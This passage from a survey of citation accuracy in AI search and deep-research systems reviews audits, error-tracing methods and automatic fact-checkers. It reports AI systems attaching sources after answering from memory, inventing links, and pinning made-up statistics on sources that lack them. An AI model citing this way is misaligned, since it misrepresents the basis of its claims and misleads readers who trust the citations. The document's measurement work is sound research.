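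Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on the document and the question mentioning the same thing, in this case Uganda. The model's internal representation of the answer, Kampala, mattered less than expected. Strengthening the components that favoured citing restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. The process that determines whether the model cites therefore seems partly separate from the one that produces the answer.

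This evidence comes from one small model and single-sentence documents. It shows what leads the model to add a citation, but not whether a particular answer came from the document. The method also identifies components that affect citation but not how they connect, and it can't always distinguish a component that makes a citation more likely from one that only makes a full stop less likely.

### Searching to confirm a guess

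Deep research systems choose what to search for, so the model's memory can shape an answer before it has read anything. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined search agents built on models from late 2025 and early 2026. More than half of their queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's reasoning, not in a search result.

*LiveBrowseComp* tested six models without search, and they found the right answer to an average of 26% of questions in at least one of four attempts. When the researchers gave the models a working search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer, the average fell to 6%. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents mainly use search to confirm guesses.

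An agent that guesses an answer before searching may still rely on what it finds, just as a doctor who suspects a disease and orders a test may still rely on the result. The agent would be post-rationalising only if it kept its guess whatever the search returned. The agents often failed to give correct answers that they could have given from memory, so what they read, or failed to find, clearly influenced them.

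Memory still accounts for part of the success of models that use search. On new questions that depended on facts from the previous 90 days, no model scored above 2% without search. With search, 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, which was 14 to 36 percentage points lower than on an older set of questions. Human searchers solved about 30% of both sets, so the new questions were probably no harder.

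### Whether reliance matters to a reader

One view is that a supportive citation justifies belief however the system found it. A reader who opens a reliable page and finds the claim there has the same evidence whether or not the model used the page. Similarly, people judge a proof by its steps, not by how the mathematician thought of it. Agreement between the model's memory and the page could even count as extra confirmation, but only if the two are independent. They may not be, since the model may have learned the fact from that page or a copy of it.

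The opposing view is that the existence of a citation is weak evidence for a claim if the system looked for a page to match its answer, because it will have passed over pages that disagree. Suppose it can find a matching page for 95% of its true claims and 50% of its false ones, since popular errors appear on many pages. A true claim is then only 1.9 times as likely as a false one to have a citation, so a reader who had given the claim a probability of 80% should raise it only to 88%.

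Attaching sources afterwards also hides the real basis of a claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) argue in the published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* that users could judge an answer by the credibility of its sources if they knew that the model had used them. If a claim about a drug came from a model's imperfect recall of web pages, a link to a medical journal makes its basis look more reliable than it was. Defenders of the first view can reply that the journal still supports the claim. That is a good reply for readers who check the page, but many readers look only at the name of the source.

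The last objection is that a system answering from memory will give wrong answers whenever its memory is wrong, and its citations may not reveal this.

### A refund rule that has changed

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) describes an employee who asks a company's search assistant to check a refund rule that the assistant got wrong. Suppose customers used to have 30 days to return a product but now have 14, and the model learned the old rule in training.

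If the search finds only the new policy, the model may still write "30 days" and cite that policy. Pagadala and colleagues tested a similar situation by giving models passages that contained the right answer. One model, Nemotron, was 16 percentage points less accurate when the conversation also included its own earlier wrong answer, stated confidently. In the policy example, a reader who opens the cited policy will see "14 days", so checking whether the source supports the claim is enough to catch the error.

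The case is harder when the search also finds an old help page that says "30 days". A model that looks for a source matching its answer will cite the old page, which fully supports the answer, and a reader who checks it will come away with a false belief. Defenders of the first view can point out that a model that relied on the old page would have misled the reader just as badly. They are right that the answer is at fault because it cites an outdated source and omits a newer one, and a reader can find both problems without knowing how the model works.

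Whether a system relies on its sources matters more over many questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system answers questions about 100 rules, ten of which have changed since its training, and that both old and new pages are online for those ten. A system that answers from memory and attaches a matching page gets only those ten wrong. A system that reads both pages and uses their dates to choose between them might get two wrong. Every citation from either system supports its claim, so both score 100% for citation recall, although the first system is right 90% of the time and the second 98%.

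A reader with a single answer therefore gains more from checking the page's date and looking for a newer version than from knowing what the model relied on. Someone choosing between the two systems needs to know what each relies on, and could find out by testing both on rules that have recently changed.

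## How often citations support claims, and where errors enter

Researchers have measured whether a system's citations support its claims far more often than they have measured what the system relied on. They can check support by opening the cited pages, but studying reliance requires some control over what the system reads. Liu, Zhang and Liang carried out the first audit of citation support in 2023, with people judging the citations of generative search engines. Language models now do most of the judging, which lets researchers check tens of thousands of claims, but the results then include the judging model's mistakes as well as the system's.

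### Audits of research reports

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues presented DeepTRACE, the audit that also measured one-sidedness, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They put 303 questions to public search and research tools through the tools' own websites. Of these, 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The results date from 27 August 2025.

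DeepTRACE splits each answer into statements and builds two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source the answer lists. The first grid records which sources each statement cites. The second records which sources support each statement, whether or not the statement cites them. GPT-5 makes these judgements. Comparing the grids gives two measures:

> citation accuracy = citations to a source that supports the statement / all citations
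>
> citation thoroughness = citations to a source that supports the statement / all statement–source pairs in which the source supports the statement

In an example from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, an answer has seven citations, and four of them lead to a source that supports the statement, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. There are ten possible pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10.

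Two of the other six measures apply only to debate questions: whether the answer is one-sided, and whether it is both one-sided and very confident. The remaining four are the share of statements relevant to the question, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, the share of listed sources the answer never cites, and the share of sources needed to support its statements.

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements without support |
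|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| You.com ARI | 39.3% | 96.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarise the citation accuracy of the deep research systems as 40–80%. This measure doesn't cover statements without a citation. Perplexity's reports had one citation for every five statements, so most citations could be accurate while most statements had no support.

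The last column is less trustworthy than the first. For three of the systems, including GPT-5 deep research, the share of relevant statements and the share of those without support add up to exactly 100%, so the two are probably not separate measurements. The paper also gives two figures for Gemini's accuracy, 50.3% and 40.3%. GPT-5's judgements of support correlated at 0.62 with people's on 100 checks.

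In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues compared models rather than finished products. They ran 14 models on 130 research questions in a research agent with web search. For each sentence-citation pair, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A sentence failed the last check if the page contradicted it, didn't mention the fact or left the matter uncertain.

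For the 11 leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of the pairs passed the factual check. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the sentence. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, down from 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, down from 59% for GPT-5.2. All of these models now have successors. The three open models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

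Two of the scoring rules probably lowered the factual scores. A citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, although it may have applied only to the last one. Each cited page also had to support the sentence by itself, so claims that draw on several pages, like the film total in Section 4, would probably fail.

### Broken and invented links

A cited link can also be broken or invented. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the links that ten models and research agents produced for 100 research questions. They counted a link as broken if it returned an error or didn't connect, then looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, and they counted broken links without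 one as invented.

Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were broken and 3% to 13% were invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rates, with 18.5% of its 11,309 links broken and 13.3% invented. OpenAI's deep research had 10.1% broken, but about two thirds of those pages had once existed, which suggests that the system found them through an out-of-date search index. Every broken link from four of OpenAI's simpler search models counted as invented, so those models may have made up the addresses.

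The test for invented pages is imperfect, because a real page that nobody archived counts as invented. Rao and colleagues still consider their rates conservative, mainly because they did not count pages as broken if they block automated visitors.

They also checked 168,021 links from three newer models and found 8.2% broken. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranged from 4.0% for questions in mathematics to 17.4% for those in medicine and health care.

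Broken links are comparatively easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their answers before finishing. Broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for the other two. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because the site charged for access or blocked automated visits, but most of those the researchers sampled led to real pages. A working link may still not support the claim it is cited for. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159, yet fewer than half of its citations passed the factual check.

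### Two studies of Google's AI Overviews

More people see citations in Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results, than in research reports. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews. They used the language model Grok 4.1 Fast to split the Overviews into claims and compare 98,020 of those claims with the pages cited in the same Overview.

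| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| The pages conflict | 1.4% |
| A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. Two people checked 100 of the verdicts, 20 of each kind, and disagreed with two of them.

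The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because Xu and colleagues did not read social media posts or videos, which made up 14% of the citations. If those sources supported every claim counted as unsupported in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The researchers found support for fewer than half the claims in the climate category, mainly because weather pages had changed before the researchers saved them.

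Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much lower support for health claims in the same product. They put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026 and could check 12,175 cited statements. A classifier judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of them. Correcting for the classifier's known errors raised the estimate to 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements in the Overviews.

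Both results could be right. Xu and colleagues' health figure comes from only 74 Overviews, which answered trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used questions from a test of medical AI. These averaged 44 words, and many had several conditions attached. They also checked only statements with a citation, while Xu and colleagues checked each claim against every readable page the Overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues' classifier was also stricter than human coders. Its labels differed from theirs on 19 of 100 sampled statements, and in 16 of those cases only the coders marked the statement as supported. Google may also have changed the product between April and September.

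Agnoli and colleagues also marked the Overviews against criteria written by doctors. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete, and those without citations scored about as well as those with them. One possible reason, discussed in Section 7, is that the model answered largely from its training and looked for matching pages afterwards. Another is that the pages were out of date or incomplete.

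### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The results so far run from 31% to 89%, but that range doesn't show which systems are best. The studies counted different things.

| Study | Date | Systems | What it counts | What it checks against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Answers from August 2025 | Public research tools | Citations | The cited page | About 40–80% supported |
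| Rao and colleagues | Published April 2026 | Ten models and agents | Links | Whether the page opens | 82–95% work |
| Xu and colleagues | Answers from March–April 2026 | AI Overviews on trending topics | All claims | Every readable page the answer cites | 89% supported |
| Onweller and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 11 commercial models | Sentence–citation pairs | The cited page alone | 39–77% supported |
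| Agnoli and colleagues | Answers from September 2026 | AI Overviews on health | Cited statements | Pages cited for the statement | 57% supported |

In Section 2, a strict judge and a lenient judge scored the invented answer about the four-day week. The strict judge accepts only S1, while the lenient judge accepts all three sentences given either source A or source C. Adding three more measures shows how much the choice of measure matters.

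| Measure | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Links that work | 100% | 100% |
| Claims with support | 33% | 100% |
| Citations that are accurate | 25% | 100% |
| Citation thoroughness | 50% | 67% |
| Answers with every claim supported | 0% | 100% |

In practice, support rates are also much lower when whole answers are counted instead of claims. In Xu and colleagues' study, 89% of claims had support, but only 42% of Overviews had support for every claim. An average Overview contains about 13 claims, any of which can fail. If every Overview had exactly 13 claims and failures occurred at random, only 22% would have full support. The actual figure is higher because failures cluster in certain Overviews. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a similar contrast in work by Wu and colleagues from 2025. Between 50% and 90% of the responses from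 seven models lacked full support, while for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

It matters which pages a claim is checked against, because systems often cite the right source in the wrong place. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that many claims are supported by a page that the answer cites for something else, and some by a search result that it never cites. Xu and colleagues would count a claim as supported if a page cited elsewhere in the Overview supports it, while Onweller and colleagues would not. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies, because every system is at least tested with the same questions and rules.

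### Which agent makes the mistake

In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues published a way to trace where these errors arise in systems that divide the work among agents. Their method compares what each agent wrote with what that agent received, and assumes for this purpose that the input was correct. The usual check instead compares the final report with the original pages.

The method applies up to three tests to each sentence. A judge model first looks for every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. It then removes the passages that have no citation and checks whether the rest are still enough to support the sentence. Finally, it keeps only the passages whose citations appear with the sentence and checks again. The error type depends on which test the sentence fails.

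Suppose an orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report, receives three notes on the four-day week. The first gives the fall in turnover at the 20 British firms and cites source A. The second gives the unchanged turnover at the Spanish factories and cites source B. The third gives the length of the British trial and has no citation.

| Error type | What the orchestrator writes | What is wrong |
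|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "Turnover fell at every British firm." (A) | None of the notes supports this |
| Uncited input reliance | "The British trial lasted six months." (A) | The only note with this fact has no citation |
| Uncited output | "Turnover at the British firms fell from 12% to 9%." | The orchestrator dropped the citation |
| Insufficient citations | "Turnover fell at the British firms but not at the Spanish factories." (A) | The citation to B is missing |

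The sentence about six months is true, and A confirms it. It still counts as an error because the orchestrator had no evidence that the fact came from A.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. For each of 20 research questions, they sampled up to ten sentences per agent. The table gives the share of sampled outputs with an error.

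| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting snippets from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising all the results of a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that worked on one document at a time were mostly reliable, and nearly all the others made many mistakes. Combining documents seems to be harder because the agent has to keep track of which source each fact came from. The model also seems to matter. TrajectoryKit, which uses the small open model gpt-oss-20b for every role, made errors in 15% of its single-document summaries, compared with 1% for MS-Agent. But the systems differ in other ways too, and nobody has yet separated the causes by running one system with different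 models in the same roles.

The method traces errors in a finished report by starting with a sentence that its citations don't support and testing the agent that wrote it. If that agent made no error, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the supporting passages, and continues until it finds an error or reaches an original page. In AI-Q, it traced 84.7% of the errors to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher, which writes the notes. In MS-Agent, it traced 52.6% to the orchestrator and the rest to the reporter, which drafts the chapters. In TrajectoryKit, it traced all of them to the orchestrator.

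Few of AI-Q's errors are attributed to its researcher, even though 71% of the researcher's sentences contain errors. This is partly because many of its notes never reach the report. The search for an error's source also runs backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if the researcher and the orchestrator both made a mistake, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. A perfect orchestrator would therefore remove fewer than the 84.7% of errors attributed to it, because some of them would remain and be traced to the researcher.

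About 70% of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator concerned citations, like the dropped link to the Berkshire Hathaway letter in Section 1. The other 30% were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to sources that didn't contain them.

These figures depend on GPT-5 mini as the judge. Hirsch and colleagues had two people classify each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settle disagreements. The method gave the same label as the people for 76% of the sentences. Corrected for chance, its agreement with them was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the first two annotators. Because the method and the people disagreed on about one label in four, the 70–30 split between error types is only approximate. The orchestrator is still likely to be the main origin of errors, because the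 difference between 84.7% and 14.8% is so large.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, the orchestrator received snippets from the cited pages in place of the researcher's notes. In the other, it received an extra instruction not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
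| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Extra instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Each change raised recall by about five percentage points, and neither significantly changed the reports' overall quality. The standard errors of the recall figures are between three and four points, so chance could explain some of the gain. The two results also aren't independent, because both use the same baseline. Still, the changes have little downside, and replacing notes with snippets addresses a weakness that was already evident from the error rates.

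### How summaries lose the source

Even an accurate summary can separate a claim from the passage that supports it. Mody (September 2026) measured this loss in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Mody retrieved five passages for each of 944 questions, shortened the passages in several ways, and gave them with the questions to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One program, based on the RECOMP method, rewrote the passages as a summary about 8% as long as the original. The model then answered from the summary and cited it.

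The citations had a precision of 0.86 when checked against the summaries, but only 0.12 when checked against the original passages. A system that treats its own notes as sources could therefore report high precision for citations that a reader can't trace to any page. Mody calls this "attribution laundering". In one example, the model answered that Virginia has 34 state parks and cited a summary that gave the same number but no source for it.

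The 0.12 does not mean that 88% of the citations were to false information, because a citation also scored zero if Mody's software found no matching source sentence. The summaries had no links to the source passages, so Mody had to reconstruct those links. For each piece of a summary, the software picked the ten source sentences with the most similar wording, and an inference model judged whether any one of them entailed the piece. This method finds no match if the summary rephrased the source heavily or combined two sentences, and it found one for only about 41% of the pieces. The same inference model also scored the citations, so its errors could count twice. A second model gave similar results on 100 questions (0.78 and 0.13), but no people checked the verdicts.

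Selecting whole sentences avoids the problem, because each sentence can keep its source's label. When Mody cut the passages to about a quarter of their length this way, precision was 0.49 against both the selected text and the originals, close to the 0.51 for the full passages. But selection can discard information that an answer needs, and the share of expected answers that the output contained fell from 0.34 to 0.26.

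A summary can preserve the link between a fact and its source page. MS-Agent summarizes each page separately, so a citation to that page still applies to everything in the summary. The link is most likely to be lost when one summary covers several pages and doesn't record which page each fact came from.

### More searching and less support

Longer research gives a system more chances to make these errors. Onweller and colleagues repeated their factual check on two models under seven limits on tool calls, such as searches and page visits.

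| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average score fell by about 42 percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus), which Onweller and colleagues describe as a fall of about 42%. In relative terms, it fell by more than half. At every limit, more than 90% of links still worked and more than 90% of pages were relevant.

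Their explanation is information overload: as a model collects more sources, it becomes worse at tracking which facts came from which. This is plausible, and consistent with the errors that Hirsch and colleagues found when agents combined documents. But GPT-5.4 lost 33 of its 62 points as the number of calls rose from two to ten. Ten calls don't return much text for a model that can take in hundreds of pages, so something else may have changed as well.

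The reports probably changed as the search limit rose. A model that can search only twice may write a few simple sentences, each taken from one page. With more searches, it can attempt comparisons, totals and detailed figures, which are harder to support. Onweller and colleagues do not give the number of claims or citations at each search limit, so it is unclear whether the models became worse at supporting the same kinds of claims or attempted harder ones.

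The scoring rules could also cause part of the fall. If longer research leads to more sentences that draw on several pages, more citations will fail because each page supports only part of the sentence. If it leads to longer passages with a single citation at the end, more sentences will be checked against a page that was cited for a different part of the passage.

Another possibility is that the model sees less of each source as the number of pages grows, because an agent with limited space may keep only a snippet or a short note from each page. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, July 2026) tested how much this matters with a small model that wrote cited briefs on 63 research topics. The sources supported 45% of the model's cited claims when it saw 400 characters of each retrieved source, and 58% when it saw 1,500. The model also made more claims when it saw more text, so a larger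 number of claims doesn't always mean weaker support. Chaganti tested only one model, far smaller than GPT-5.4 or Opus, and did not vary the number of searches. The result shows that seeing less of each source can reduce support, but not that this caused the fall in Onweller and colleagues' test.

DeepTRACE shows that more research does not always make citations worse. GPT-5's deep research mode had a citation accuracy of 79%, against 31% for its ordinary search mode, even though it listed more sources (18 against 14 on average) and wrote four times as many statements. The two modes may differ in much more than the amount of searching, but whatever OpenAI changed more than made up for any overload.

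An experiment could separate these explanations by varying only the number of sources, keeping the set of requested claims and the amount of text from each source constant. If support still fell as the number of sources grew, overload would be the likely cause.

Even if overload is the cause, limiting searches could make answers worse, because an agent that stops after two tool calls might cite source A accurately but never find source B.

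## Automatic checking and its errors

Most of the support rates in the last section are based on judgments by language models. People can't easily do this checking instead, because a research report may contain hundreds of claims and a specialist can need hours to check a hard one. But some of the models' mistakes are regular enough to measure and correct.

### The standard procedure

Many automatic checkers follow a procedure that developed from FActScore, a measure of factual accuracy for long machine-written texts, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It now has five steps:

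1. **Split.** A language model breaks the answer into short claims, each with one piece of information.
2. **Make each claim stand alone.** The model replaces words such as "he" or "the trial" with names.
3. **Fetch the evidence.** The program takes passages from the cited page or searches for others.
4. **Judge.** A second model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. **Aggregate.** The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims.

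The second step was added later because FActScore's short claims often lost their context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes several versions that include it. SAFE rewrites the claims after splitting them, while VeriScore does both at once and tries to keep dates and places inside the claim. SAFE also changes the score to measure how many of a target number of facts the answer supplies, because an answer with fewer claims can have a larger share of them supported. SmoothScore, the measure of overstatement in Section 5, skips the first step and keeps each conclusion whole.

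### One sentence taken apart

Suppose an answer contains the sentence "Over six months, the four-day week cut turnover at 20 UK software firms by a quarter", with a link to source A. A model might split it like this:

| Part | Does A support it? |
|---|---|
| The firms had a four-day week. | Yes |
| There were 20 firms. | Yes |
| They were UK software firms. | Yes |
| The trial lasted six months. | Yes |
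| Turnover fell by a quarter. | Yes |

The sentence scores 100% even though, without a control group, A can't establish that the shorter week caused the fall. That causal claim is in the word "cut", and none of the five parts includes it. A more careful model would add a sixth part, "The four-day week caused the fall", which would fail. The score would then be 83%, which still looks fairly good although the failed part is the one the user asked about.

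The last part also no longer specifies where turnover fell, so a program that searches all the available documents may fetch source B, the Spanish study that found no difference, and reject a correct claim. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that puts the population of France in 2026 at 64.5 million, excluding the overseas departments. The checker RefChecker reduces this to "France has population of 64.5 million" and puts the year and the exclusion in separate statements. A page that counts the overseas departments would then seem to refute the shortened statement.

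VeriScore treats the French sentence as a single claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim count as wrong. TriQua instead attaches the year and the exclusion to the main statement and scores each separately. On 157 machine-written biographies, TriQua's scores were slightly closer to human scores than VeriScore's were, with an average error 4% to 10% smaller.

Better splitting can't solve every problem, because evidence that falls short of entailment can make each part of a claim more likely but the whole less likely, or the whole more likely but a part less likely, as the chess tournament in Section 3 showed. In an example from Srikanth and Rudinger, a man stands by a sculpture with a mallet and chisel, and the claim is that he is trying to finish a sculpture for a church. We then learn that he has just struck the granite for the first time. This makes it more likely that he is working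 on a sculpture and less likely that he is trying to finish it, and has no bearing on whether it is for a church. The whole claim becomes less likely, but we can't derive that from the three parts by a fixed rule.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. A program that checks statements one at a time also misses misleading implications created by their order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) describes test texts made entirely of true statements, rearranged to suggest that one event caused another.

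### Whether splitting is worth it

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether splitting a claim into parts makes automatic checking more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change in accuracy when GPT-4 judged the parts instead of the whole, and mixed results for smaller checkers. Splitting made checking two to four times as expensive.

In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small open models check the who, what, when, where, why and how of each claim separately. On one set of short claims, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. It recovered to 78.7% when the model also compared the passages it had found with the full claim. Across the ten comparisons in which splitting claims had reduced accuracy, this added step recovered 53% of the loss.

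Splitting a claim into parts helps when correct details hide a wrong one. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a gene variant has two chemical effects on nerve cells and causes certain neurons to degenerate. Only the last part was wrong. A model accepted the whole claim but rejected the last part when it saw that part alone. The evidence has to be split as well. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved verdicts when each part came with its own evidence, but made no difference or made them worse when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim.

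Splitting a text into pieces before checking it can save money if a cheap model judges the pieces. *PremiseCheck* (2026) checks factual statements in peer reviews by having a language model split each comment and a small model judge the pieces. It performed as well as GPT-5.5 did when judging whole comments, at about half the cost.

A checker can test the parts of a sentence separately to find where it goes wrong, but it should also test the whole sentence before passing it.

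### Small classifiers and large judges

Either an entailment classifier or a judge model can check whether a document supports a claim. An entailment classifier, usually a small model trained only for this task, takes a document and a claim and returns a label or a probability. A judge model is a general language model that follows written instructions. MiniCheck, a classifier trained on artificial examples, matched GPT-4 in 2024 at far lower cost.

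Checkers are usually compared on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. The measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the six best published systems as of November 2026, which scored between 77.8% and 79.5%. The four whose size is known have 9 or 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines three models, also scored 79.5%. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it did no better than the large general model among the three used alone.

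Scores varied widely between datasets. All six systems scored about 90% on REVEAL, but only 59% to 61% on ExpertQA, which consists of answers to specialists' questions and is closer to a research report. Incorrect labels may explain some of this gap. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked experts to re-examine ExpertQA claims on which their own checker disagreed with the label, and the experts often agreed with the checker.

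Paying more for a general judge may not help much either. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on 624 pairs of a claim and a citation, many with planted errors. In one pair, the claim was that the Taylor series is a finite sum, but the cited textbook page defines it as an infinite one. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest. The eight models' F1 scores for recognising support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with overlapping margins of error. But the citation supported the claim in only about 115 pairs, which is too few to rule out real differences between the models.

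Cheap models can at least handle the easy cases. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, two fast models both judged a claim supported with high confidence in 20% of cases, and those judgments were right 98.7% of the time. A more expensive model or a person can then check the rest.

### More roles or a larger model

A developer who wants better verdicts can use a larger model, ask the same model several times, or divide the work among several roles. In November 2026, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues compared these options in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, using 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, every procedure received the same evidence, which mixed the fact-checkers' findings with passages about other claims, and none could search for more. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

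The procedure with several roles is called a Tribunal. Two models propose quotations for or against the claim, and software confirms that the quotations exist. An auditor model then reads each quotation without being told which side proposed it, and fixed rules turn the auditor's readings into a verdict or an abstention. In the table, "decided" means any verdict except "not enough information".

| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Decided | Decided verdicts that were correct | Seconds per claim |
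|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 203 | 75% | 46 |
| One model, 27 billion parameters | 156 | 146 | 81% | 123 |
| Five votes by the 9-billion model | 196 | 212 | 77% | 192 |
| Tribunal of 9-billion models | 164 | 166 | 78% | 111 |

The larger model did worse because it answered more often that there was not enough information to decide. One claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The smaller model accepted this as support, as the fact-checkers had, while the larger one answered that there was not enough information. Under the strict standard in Section 4, the larger model was right. Pavlíček and colleagues had also developed their instructions on the smaller model and switched off extended reasoning, so the result does not show how model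 size affects checking in general.

The Tribunal lost most of its points by abstaining. Using the small model's verdict whenever the Tribunal abstained raised the total to 195, about the same as five votes achieved with a similar amount of computing.

Using models from different companies did not make the errors independent. The researchers tested the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size. Both models misjudged 124 of the same claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Agreement between two such judges therefore deserves little more weight than one verdict.

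In a last test, the researchers removed the fact-checkers' findings and left only the passages about other claims. The small model still gave verdicts on 43 of the 300 claims, and the Tribunal on 38. The Tribunal labelled the claim that a year as a vegan saves 365 animals "refuted", based on a passage that mentioned a prank website called React 365. Most of the verdicts in this test nevertheless matched the fact-checkers'. Some of the passages may have been relevant by chance, or the models may have answered from memory. A judge that answers from memory will pass a true claim even when the cited source doesn't support it.

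### How well checkers agree with experts

Researchers usually measure a checker's errors against human verdicts, so errors in those verdicts matter too. Huang and colleagues recruited specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims from research reports on questions in their own fields. The specialists judged whether the wider literature supported each claim, not only whether the cited page did. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these contained a planted error.

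The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored about 80%, so the specialists must have accepted at least a quarter of the planted errors. They probably do better on ordinary claims, most of which are sound.

The researchers then showed the specialists the verdicts and reasons of three increasingly strong checking programs, one at a time, and let them revise their answers. Accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first round, specialists who had been wrong switched to the program's correct verdict about four times in five, and those who had been right kept their answer about as often when the program was wrong. When both were wrong, which happened on 11% of the claims, the specialist never found the right answer. So reviewing a program's reasons is much easier than checking from scratch, but it doesn't correct errors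 that the person and the program share.

Huang and colleagues used the revised verdicts on 621 claims to test several checkers, all running on GPT-4.1, which is now old.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it passed | Passed claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
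| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% |

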